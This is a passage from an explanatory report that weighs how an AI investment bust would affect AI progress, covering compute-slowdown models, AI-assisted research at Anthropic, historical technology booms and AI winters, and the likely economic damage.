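5. Open models catch up with the best closed ones, and profit margins shrink.
6. Investors put less money into research, and progress slows further.

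The third step matters a good deal. Suppose a software engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half working out what to build. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 55% of a week, so the engineer is only about 1.8 times as productive. Making the coding a hundred times faster would raise this to just under two times.

This case is consistent with everything AI achieved in 2026, so further proofs wouldn't refute it. Messy work provides better evidence against it. METR found that AI improved at similar rates on the messier tasks in its collection, though from a lower starting level. In January 2026, the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin dismissed most of an AI's work as "garbage". By May, he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days what people with advanced finance degrees would usually need weeks or months to do. This is one manager's impression rather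 than a measurement, but it is relevant because finance has much less automatic checking than mathematics.

80,000 Hours also expects researchers to find new ways to improve AI, as they have every year or two, as long as compute and research talent keep growing. A bust would stop that growth. The plateau is therefore most likely to last if it arrives before AI can handle messy work and then drives away the investors funding this research, which could happen even if the method has no permanent flaw.

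### A backlash that outlives the crash

A crash would hurt many people who never chose to invest in AI. Ramzanali (2026) explains in *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, that some of the private loans that fund data centres come from pension funds, life insurers and retirement accounts. Ramzanali wants the US Congress to prepare its response now. The proposals include prosecuting fraud, refusing to bail out AI firms, regulating large digital companies like utilities and setting up a new agency to oversee them.

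One proposal could block a likely route to recovery. Ramzanali calls for a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 US law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. The new law would separate algorithms from data centres and, depending on its details, could prevent hyperscalers from using their profits to rescue AI developers or to build models themselves. A law passed in a crisis can outlast it. The separation of banks lasted until 1999, long after the anger over the 1929 crash had faded.

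Other parts of the plan would help AI research continue. Ramzanali wants the government to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and to fund research that companies drop. The plan would probably do more to change who controls AI than to stop it.

A crash could also damage AI's reputation. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that people would dismiss talk of human-level AI as salesmanship and bright young people would turn away from AI safety research. The post is about safety, but a discredited industry would probably have trouble recruiting other researchers too.

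Legal and political pressure is growing even without a crash. *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026) points to a US appeals court's copyright ruling against AI developers and to their possible liability for damage done by badly controlled AI agents. *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026) adds that the November elections ended AI companies' "free pass".

But a backlash would hold AI back for a decade only if lawmakers restricted the development of models, not just the financial deals behind them, and those restrictions survived changes of government. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, or lack the chips and researchers to carry on alone. Ramzanali warns that lawmakers tend to rush after a crash and shelve broader reforms, which makes even the limits on model development doubtful.

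80,000 Hours argues that a severe crackdown could delay AI progress a lot but probably wouldn't prevent it forever, because AI's military and economic advantages would be too large. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, but a country that gave up AI while its rivals kept going would have no such easy substitute. A lasting backlash is therefore more plausible if models have also stopped improving, since countries would lose less by restricting them.

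### Slow change without a stall

AI's effects could also arrive slowly, without a collapse. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. They use "normal" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it.

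Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as language models. Innovation turns these into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. In diffusion, those products spread as people and organisations learn to work differently. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. He and Kapoor expect diffusion to trail technical ability by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it happens.

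The Riemann proof fits this picture quite well, because a model can settle a famous problem without changing how a hospital works. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's October results, but has no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in them. AI revenue fits less well, because it is already growing much faster than a wait of decades would suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that much of this revenue comes from programming and other work where mistakes are fairly easy to correct.

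If adoption takes decades, revenue may arrive too late to pay for the next increases in compute, and AI progress could slow even while the technology is working well.

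## How far AI progress depends on continued spending

When revenue arrives late or lenders pull back, AI developers get less new compute than they planned. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much that would slow AI progress. In the paper's model, progress slows in proportion to compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, AI improves half as fast. The model leaves out the possibility that AI takes over AI research, and much more evidence on that has appeared since they wrote the paper.

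### Two equations

Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their first equation relates it to compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is the compute used to train a model, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training methods improve. If A triples, a developer can train a model that would have needed three times as much compute with the old methods. The product A × C is "effective compute", and F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

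The second equation describes where better methods come from:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves, and E is the compute that developers use for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that finding new ideas gets harder more quickly as the easy ones run out. Economists have used equations of this form for research in general since the 1990s.

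A cut in compute therefore slows AI progress in two ways, by shrinking training runs and by reducing the number of discoveries. The second effect could be large because, as Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain, the run that produces a named model is only the last step in a long process of exploration. Before that run, companies use compute to test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release.

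The proportional rule follows in five steps:

1. By the first equation, the time horizon grows at a rate of γ × (growth of C + growth of A). Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
2. By the second equation, if E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If A grew faster than that, ideas would get harder to find faster than the extra experiments could make up for, and A would slow down again.
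3. Suppose that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute. Then C and E both grow at the same rate, g.
4. Putting these together, the time horizon grows at a rate of γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
5. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, the growth of the time horizon is a fixed multiple of the growth of compute.

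### The check on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families that each include several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, and it explained about 91% of the variation that remained after they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level (R² = 0.906).

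The line flattened a little for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which uses compute inefficiently for a large model. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949.

The fit is good, but it rests on only two model families, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Llama's were measured directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. The paper doesn't treat the result as decisive. The check also covers only the first equation. Comparing models built with the same methods can't show how fast methods would improve if experiments became scarce, which matters more in a bust.

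### What a slowdown would cost

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They forecast that AI will reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend would suggest. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

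If AI can do eight-hour tasks, reaching 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, requires a 21-fold increase, or 4.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 2.6 years. If compute grew half as fast, doubling every year instead of quadrupling, each doubling of the time horizon would take 14 months, and reaching 167 hours would take about 5.1 years. Starting from the recent pace of a doubling every four months, the same slowdown would lengthen the time from about 1.5 years to about 2.9.

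An appendix adds human researchers to the second equation. If a developer's compute grew half as fast but its staff kept growing by 60% a year, as OpenAI's had, progress would slow by about 45% instead of 50%. Going from eight hours to 167 hours would then take a little over four and a half years. A bust would probably slow hiring too, which would move the estimate back towards 5.1 years.

Another appendix accounts for the flattening at the top of the line by assuming that the benefit of compute shrinks as compute grows. This makes the delays much longer. For one-week tasks, for instance, the delay rises from two years to seven.

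### From less spending to less compute

Under the proportional rule, halving spending would slow AI progress by less than half, because old chips keep working. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer adds 1.2 units of compute in a year for every unit it already has. If it buys only half as much, it ends the year with 1.6 units instead of 2.2, and its progress that year runs at about 60% of the old pace.

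The slowdown gets worse if purchases stay at the lower level, because the same number of new chips is a smaller addition to a larger stock. Ignoring chips that wear out and improvements in new chips, progress falls to about 40% of the old pace in the second year and about 30% in the third. So a brief cut in spending is much less harmful than a long one, even if both begin equally suddenly.

### When compute stops growing or shrinks

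The proportional rule implies that the time horizon stops growing if g is zero and shrinks if g is negative. But the time horizon of the best available model can't shrink, because a developer that loses half its chips still has the models it has already trained.

The first result is also too pessimistic, because the rule describes only the long-run pace of progress. In the second equation, A keeps rising as long as anyone runs experiments. With E fixed, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress fades over many years instead of stopping at once.

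How slowly it fades depends on β, which the proportional rule doesn't need. The table below shows the time needed to go from eight-hour to 16-hour tasks. It sets β at 1 and λ at 0.95, values whose ratio matches an estimate that Whitfill and colleagues use. It also uses their estimates that better methods make compute 3.5 times as effective each year and that γ is 0.454.

| Research compute | By the proportional rule | By the full equations |
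|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing about fourfold a year | 7 months | 7 months |
| Grows half as fast | 14 months | About 11 months, with later doublings slower |
| Stops growing | Never | About 2.8 years |
| Halves at once, then stays level | Never, and new models are worse | About 12.5 years |

In the last case, new models don't match the old ones for about a year and a half, the time better methods take to make up for the lost compute.

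If compute stops growing, the time horizon doubles in about 2.8 years, but it doesn't double again until about 16 years after the freeze. This looks much like a stall, although nothing has blocked the technology. If β is 0.5, with λ lowered to match, the first doubling takes less than two years and the second comes less than six years after the freeze. The same equations can therefore produce either a stall or a slowdown, depending on the value of β, which nobody has measured well.

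The rate of algorithmic progress is just as uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 3.5-fold a year runs from about 1.9-fold to about 37-fold. Epoch AI warns that different statistical assumptions can change some estimates of this kind by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data, or from a few innovations that help mainly at larger scale. Those innovations would help a developer less once its compute stopped growing, so the table may be too optimistic about a freeze.

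The model is most reliable for a moderate slowdown that resembles the period its data covers. For a freeze, it gives a useful estimate of the direction of the effect and a very rough one of its size. In a sharp fall, much depends on what managers choose to protect. They could cut experiments to save the next training run, which would keep new models coming for a while but hold back later ones. They could also take chips away from paying customers, though in a bust they would need the revenue.

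### Compute could slow down without a bust

Even if investors stay willing, compute would probably grow more slowly as lead times lengthen. Epoch AI bases its estimate of an extra year per tenfold increase on what larger projects require, counting from the first plans to the finished model:

| What a developer has to do | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
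| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These delays add up because investors wait for the results of one expansion before they pay for the next. Starting from $15 billion in 2025, OpenAI would reach Epoch AI's trillion dollars' worth of compute in 2035 rather than 2030 if the value of its compute grew about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. That is roughly half the old growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Even without a crash, Epoch AI's estimate therefore implies a slowdown close to the one in the worked example, where the time needed doubles from 2.6 to 5.1 years. If chips also get cheaper, so that a dollar buys 1.4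 times as much compute each year, total compute still grows about two-thirds as fast as before, and the time in the worked example rises to only nearly four years.

Lead times can be shortened. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes a year or two. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be about half as large as its main estimate. Developers could also delay the slowdown in training compute by a year or two by moving a larger share of their chips to training.

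The leading developers can also grow temporarily by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. In a separate 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that much of that compute still belonged to or served others, so Anthropic and OpenAI could expand their own compute faster than the world's total supply grew. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as chip production allows. AI capex is already near $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production would take "dramatic economic changes".

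### The escape that the model rules out

In a **software-only singularity**, AI speeds up AI progress by finding better methods, which produce still better AI on the same chips. If this happened, a bust would matter much less, because progress could continue, and even accelerate, after developers stopped buying hardware.

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that experiments are the only input to new methods. A million brilliant AI researchers would then make no difference without chips to test their ideas on, which rules out a singularity driven by AI researchers alone. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable, and limit their forecasts to the period before any such singularity begins.

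In the appendix that includes researchers, research effort is E^(1−α) × L^α, where E is experimental compute, L is labour and α is how much labour matters relative to experiments. Suppose AI supplies all the labour, and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the effective number of AI researchers because the same chips can run twice as many. Progress can then speed up without more experimental compute only if α × λ/β is greater than 1.

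The appendix's estimates, based on data on OpenAI, are 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β. Their product is 0.64, so each improvement would still be harder to reach than the last, and progress would fade. But better methods make AI researchers cleverer as well as cheaper to run. If doubling algorithmic efficiency tripled the useful labour, the condition would just be met (2 to the power of 1.57 is about 3). Nobody has a good estimate of that multiple. These estimates therefore neither rule out a software-only singularity nor show that one is likely, and evidence from inside the AI companies matters more.

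### What AI already does in AI research

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

The 26% is a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If it were a share of researchers' time and Claude did that part instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would still take as long as before. The full effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead.

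METR tried to measure that effect directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using evidence that included internal data on released and unreleased models. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models have been getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

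The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence that would be most useful for judging how research would go with less compute.

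Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested other explanations for the improvement in early 2026. Anthropic might simply have been catching up with its rivals, or might have made a one-off jump in training compute. Its Mythos model cost users about five times as much as earlier ones, so it may have been about five times as large. A jump like that brings future progress forward but can't be repeated every few months. METR's findings are compatible with this kind of explanation for late 2025, when factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more, but they make it a poor explanation of what has happened since.

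Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A bust in 2028 would then be largely irrelevant to AI progress. But the extrapolation is based on a period when Anthropic was adding compute very quickly, so it can't show what would happen if that stopped.

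### Choosing better experiments

Human researchers also decide which experiments are worth running, a skill they call research taste. It is especially relevant to a bust because a researcher who chooses well needs fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The paper compared the AIs with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits.

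The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better taste alone would set off a self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%.

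Taken at face value, this advantage means an AI could do as much with 40 hours of computing as a human expert could with 92. A developer that switched from human taste to such an AI could lose half its experimental compute and be no worse off. But the leading developers already use such models, so they would already have most of this gain before a bust began. To offset falling compute, the models' taste would have to keep improving during the bust, and so far it has improved with the help of ever larger training runs.

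The quality of the AIs' final results has also kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, so the models are getting much quicker at matching experts but are not pulling ahead of them any faster than before. The tasks were deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback. Judging a research plan before anyone has run it seems to be harder for AI. On TASTE, a similarly named benchmark from Anthropic, the best model agreed with experienced researchers' choices between safety research proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

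Results from real research sessions look somewhat better. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in such sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The improvement is substantial, but Anthropic was testing its own product on its own work.

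### AI researchers need chips too

According to Whitfill and colleagues, progress can double in speed only if compute grows twice as fast. Their rule covers all research compute, including compute used for experiments, so METR's finding that *training* compute had not caused the acceleration does not necessarily contradict it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiments account for much of the difference. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives their employer a strong reason to buy more compute. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration drops from 80% to less than half. The calculation uses AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on that exact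 formula.

Under this formula, if a bust halved a developer's research compute but left its labour unchanged, software progress would slow by about 27%. The developer could return to the old pace with about 1.8 times as much labour, which sounds achievable when AI can do the work.

But AI labour also runs on chips. Once AI does nearly all the research, halving a developer's compute halves both the experiments and the number of AI researchers it can run. The exponents on these two inputs add up to 1, so progress halves too. Anthropic seems to expect something similar. In its most extreme scenario, full recursive self-improvement, compute alone limits the pace of progress, according to The Decoder's account of a report the company published in June.

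If a bust happened today, AI-led research would probably offset some of the slowdown in AI progress, but not all of it. If AI has doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, and this gain survives when compute stops growing, the time to go from eight-hour to 16-hour tasks in the earlier table falls from 2.8 years to 1.4. That is still more than twice the seven months under the old trend, and the next doubling would again take much longer.

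Lay-offs are one way a bust could turn into a lasting stall, but a developer whose models can run experiments, write code and choose sensible next steps would need fewer of the researchers it let go. As AI takes over more of the work, recovery depends more on access to chips than on keeping a research team together.

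## What earlier technology booms left behind

Investors have put too much money into useful technologies before. In *Progress and peril* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) lists four examples: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Each began with a real breakthrough, attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and ended in a fall in investment and a recession.

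The list is good evidence that such booms can end badly, but it doesn't show how long the damage lasts. Investment and technology can recover at very different speeds. American telecoms companies spent less on their networks in 2024 than in 2000, although those networks now carry vastly more traffic. AI research had far less funding to lose in the late 1980s, yet it took about 25 years to recover.

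### Railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway when the Railway Mania took hold. Share prices doubled between 1843 and autumn 1845, according to the research website *Railway Mania*. Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (2024) puts total investment in the mania at 15–20% of a year's GDP, while his *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012) implies nearer 30%. Investment in the peak year alone was 7% of GDP, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. For comparison, the capex that the four largest hyperscalers forecast for 2026 is a little over 2% of US GDP.

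Railway shares peaked in mid-1845 and fell fairly steadily for about four years, but investment kept rising until 1847, when about twice as many people were building railways as were serving in the British Army. Investors had bought their shares with a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, which companies called in as they built. Investment then fell, and by the early 1850s companies had built only half of the roughly 8,000 miles of new line that Parliament had approved. Todd expects a similar delay between a fall in AI shares and a fall in AI spending.

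Railways cost more to build and run than investors had expected, and demand was lower. Investors had hoped for 10% dividends, but ordinary shares paid an average of 1.83% in 1850 and 3.06% in 1858, no better than a safe government bond. Odlyzko quotes an 1855 article in *The Economist* that admired the railways' engineering but said that "commercially, they are great failures".

The trains kept running, though, and more people wanted to use them. The network reached about 10,000 miles by 1860. Investors distrusted ordinary railway shares but still bought bonds and preference shares, which had a prior claim on profits and paid about 5%. Investment took roughly 15 years to return to about its 1840s level in money terms, and the new wave, from 1862 to 1866, was still smaller relative to the economy.

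People in towns without a railway feared being left behind, which created demand for new lines. Financiers met this demand by finding ways to hide how much the railways were borrowing. Britain gained another 5,000 miles of track, and investors suffered two more crashes, in 1866 and 1867.

Railway technology seems to have kept improving. Ville's *Transport* (2004) puts railway productivity growth at 2.2% a year from 1830 to 1860, compared with 0.8% for canals during their own main period of growth. The railway figure is a 30-year average, so it doesn't show whether improvement slowed after 1847.

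### Telecoms after 2000

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) describes how new technology and new regulations set off a telecoms boom in 1997. Forecasts of demand turned out to be very wrong. One popular claim was that internet traffic doubled every three months, a sixteenfold increase each year. Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*, lists this among the boom's "most destructive myths". He estimates that traffic on the main American long-distance links only about doubled each year.

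US broadband providers' capital spending rose from $55.1 billion in 1996 to $118.1 billion in 2000, then fell 52% to $57.0 billion in 2003, according to the *2021 Broadband Capex Report* (2022) from USTelecom, the industry's trade association. In 2021 it was $86.0 billion, the highest in twenty years. In 2024 it was $89.6 billion, still 24% below the peak, according to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025). Adjusting for inflation would make the gap much wider.

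Information technology kept improving through the crash of the early 2000s, even as spending on it fell. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms, Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco) found that companies cut research budgets by perhaps 4% in 2002 and a bit more in 2003, from a record level. The best optical systems could send 20 gigabits a second down a single fibre in 1996, 400 in 2000 and 1,600 a few years later. Growth in capacity slowed from 115% a year to about 60%. The speed of Intel's processors rose more slowly after 2000 than in the late 1990s, but still faster than before 1997. Internet traffic roughly doubled during 2001.

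Falling prices partly explain how businesses could spend less on technology and still get more of it. By Doms' figures, American businesses spent 3–4% less on information technology at the end of 2003 than at the end of 2000, but bought about 12% more after adjusting for price and quality. They bought about two-thirds more computing equipment but about 11% less communications equipment, so the damage was concentrated in communications, the sector that had overbuilt most.

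Even outside telecoms, the boom didn't return quickly. The San Francisco Fed (2005) noted that growth in IT investment had picked up but not regained its late-1990s pace. The next long technology boom began in 2009. Axios' *How the Great Recession teed off tech's long boom* (2018) attributes it to near-zero interest rates and to earlier investment in fibre, wireless broadband and software tools, which had begun to pay off.

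Suppose AI capex halved and then stayed at the lower level for decades. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, companies would be buying as much new compute as before the bust after about two years, and their purchases would then grow by 40% a year. Growth that slow would probably mean a long slowdown in AI like the one Nesov describes, whereas telecoms could carry their growing traffic with spare fibre and better equipment.

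### The two AI winters

An "AI winter" is a period when disappointment with AI leads to deep cuts in its funding. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, describes a chain reaction in which researchers become pessimistic, the press follows, funders withdraw and serious research ends. A similar process would make a stall in AI progress self-sustaining.

Historians disagree about whether the AI winter of the mid-1970s happened. The usual account begins with the Lighthill report of 1973, a critical British review of the field. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the AI community grew steadily throughout the decade. According to his lecture slides, membership of the AI group within the ACM, a society for computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

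Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost easy government money, as the podcast network TWiT reports. Technology's Stories, a history publication, still describes American AI between 1956 and 1996 as two booms, each followed by a bust. Membership doesn't measure funding, so the leading laboratories could have lost money while the field grew. But membership almost tripled during the slump, so the slump is poor evidence that collapses last.

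The winter of the late 1980s was much more serious. Governments had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The AI industry was worth about a billion dollars, tiny compared with railways or telecoms, and it began to collapse around 1987. Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, calls this the real AI winter and describes it as a two-decade slump. By Haigh's count, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s.

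Young researchers suffered most, because grants became harder to get and graduate students and postdocs had fewer opportunities. Haigh found no sign that established professors left in large numbers or that universities stopped teaching AI. Companies also kept using the ideas behind expert systems under other names, such as "business logic".

With the dominant methods discredited, researchers had more room to try others, as Remmelt expects after an AI crash. But the revival took a long time. It came around 2012, when neural networks trained on graphics chips began to beat older methods by wide margins at recognising images. Video games had funded the development of those chips, and the images came from the internet. Much of what ended the winter therefore came from outside AI research, so this slump is the closest of these cases to a stable stall. But serious research never stopped, and the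 people who kept working through the slump were ready to use the chips when they arrived.

### Which slump an AI bust would resemble

| Boom | Time until investment recovered | Technology during the slump | What restarted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 15 years | Seems to have kept improving | Demand for new lines and new kinds of finance |
| US telecoms, 1990s | Still below its peak after 24 years | Kept improving, but more slowly | Cheaper equipment, low interest rates and new uses for the networks |
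| AI, mid-1970s | A few leading laboratories lost funding | The field kept growing | The field may not have needed a restart |
| AI, late 1980s | About 25 years, judging by conference attendance | Research shrank | New methods, graphics chips and online data |

Customers kept using railways and telecoms after the crashes, and engineers could improve both without a construction boom. They could invent better lasers, for example, without laying more cable. AI researchers in the late 1980s depended much more directly on funders who had lost confidence in them.

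Today's AI industry has far more customers than expert systems had, and the hyperscalers can draw on profits from other businesses. A bust that began with high interest rates or too much debt would probably look more like the telecoms crash than the collapse of expert systems in the late 1980s.

The telecoms comparison is less reassuring for research, because AI researchers need new chips far more than telecoms engineers needed new cable. A bust as deep as the one in telecoms would slow AI more than the telecoms crash slowed networks. If models had already stopped improving, the late 1980s would be a better comparison, because funders would have lost confidence in the research as well as in the buildings.

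### Chips don't last like track

Railway track and optical fibre last for decades, so whoever takes over a bankrupt network can use it for a long time. Most of the money in the AI boom goes on IT equipment, which loses value much faster. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) uses a standard rule of thumb that a quarter of spending on a new data centre goes on the building and three quarters on IT equipment.

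Estimates of how long AI chips last range from Storm's two or three years to the six that Alphabet expects from its servers. Part of the disagreement is about what "last" means, since a chip that still works can be worth very little. Doms gives the example of a $1,000 computer that loses $200 in value in a year only because computer prices fell 20%.

The same reasoning gives a rough value for used AI chips. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, a three-year-old chip that works as well as new is worth 1/1.4³, or about 36%, of its original price. After six years it is worth about 13%. In a data centre that cost $10 billion, the $7.5 billion of equipment would be worth about $2.7 billion after three years and $1 billion after six. Older chips also tend to use more electricity for the same work, which would lower these values further.

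A bust could change the numbers in either direction. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, warns that because AI hardware is specialised, owners would get very low prices if many had to sell at once. Nesov expects those low prices to help the next developers. On the other hand, old chips would stay competitive for longer if a bust delayed better ones. Businesses may have kept their computers longer after 2000, which would have reduced sales of new machines, though Doms regards the evidence as circumstantial. The best sign of a longer useful life for AI chips is that rents rose even for older models in 2025, but that was during a shortage.

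The building, cooling system and power connection should outlast the chips. They make up the smaller part of the cost but, by Epoch AI's estimates, take far longer to build than chips take to buy. BIS counts electricity and grid equipment among the boom's worst bottlenecks, so an abandoned site with a working power connection could save its next owner years. It would save less time if new chips needed more cooling or more power per rack than the old building could provide.

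Fibre networks had short-lived parts too. The glass lasted, but operators had to replace the electronics at each end to use faster systems. A new owner could refit a data centre in much the same way, but would pay far more because chips account for most of the cost. Leftover hardware would therefore help most in a recovery that began within about three years. If recovery took six years or more, developers would inherit useful sites but would have to buy nearly all their computing power again.

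### What a few famous cases can't show

The BIS list contains only booms that ended badly. Britain also had a railway boom in the 1830s, with about £70 million of investment. Share prices collapsed in that boom too, but construction continued, and investors eventually earned more than they would have from government bonds. Odlyzko argues that economists including Joseph Schumpeter misjudged it because they looked only at the early crash. For the first year or two, a crash in AI shares could look much the same whether it ended like the boom of the 1830s or that of the 1840s.

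The causes of the recessions are also hard to establish. BIS attributes them to the fall in investment, but the Great Depression, which followed the electrification boom, had many causes. In the 1840s the economy also affected the railways, since *Railway Mania* gives an economic downturn as one reason railway profits fell.

Aldasoro and colleagues compare the AI boom with booms in oil, mining and property as well as technology, which can make it look smaller. AI investment was about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025, half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were each more than five times as large relative to GDP. When earlier booms ended, GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average, and the largest drop followed the fairly small dot-com boom, so size alone is a poor guide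 to the damage. AI spending has also grown a lot since mid-2025, and *The AI investment race* now ranks the buildout among the largest technology-driven booms in American history.

The list is also biased towards success. Railways, electricity and the internet are famous partly because they worked out. Nuclear power, Aaronson and Barak's example of a fizzle, isn't on the list, so the list can't show how often technologies recover. Even a random sample of this size would leave the odds very uncertain. Railways, telecoms and AI after 1987 all recovered as technologies, but if only 37% of technologies recovered from such slumps, three chosen at random would still all recover about one time in twenty.

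AI has begun to do much of the research needed to improve itself, which none of these earlier technologies could do. The slump after 1987 may therefore be too pessimistic a guide to what would follow an AI collapse, if developers could still afford enough chips.

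## What a bust would do to the economy and to AI funding

The number of chips AI developers could buy after a bust would depend on who still had money and wanted to spend it on AI. Several institutions have estimated the economic damage, and their larger scenarios take 1–2% off GDP, comparable to a mild recession. Even if the wider economy could absorb such a loss, it might ruin many of the companies that pay for AI.

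### How the damage would spread

Economists who model a crash start from a baseline, which is their forecast without a crash. They then add shocks: share prices fall, companies cut capital spending, lenders tighten credit, or people expect AI to raise productivity less. They run the shocks through a model to get a second forecast, and the gap between the two forecasts is their estimate of the damage.

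A fall in share prices would hurt the economy mainly because households spend less when they become poorer. The US stock market was worth 132% of a year's output in 2001 and 226% by January 2026, according to *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026). A 30% fall would now wipe out wealth equal to about 68% of a year's output, compared with 40% in 2001. Foreigners also own more American shares than they did a decade ago, so some of them would cut their spending too.

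A fall in AI capital spending would directly hurt builders and equipment makers, many of them in Asia. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article on scenarios from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes an unprecedented export boom in the region. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth.

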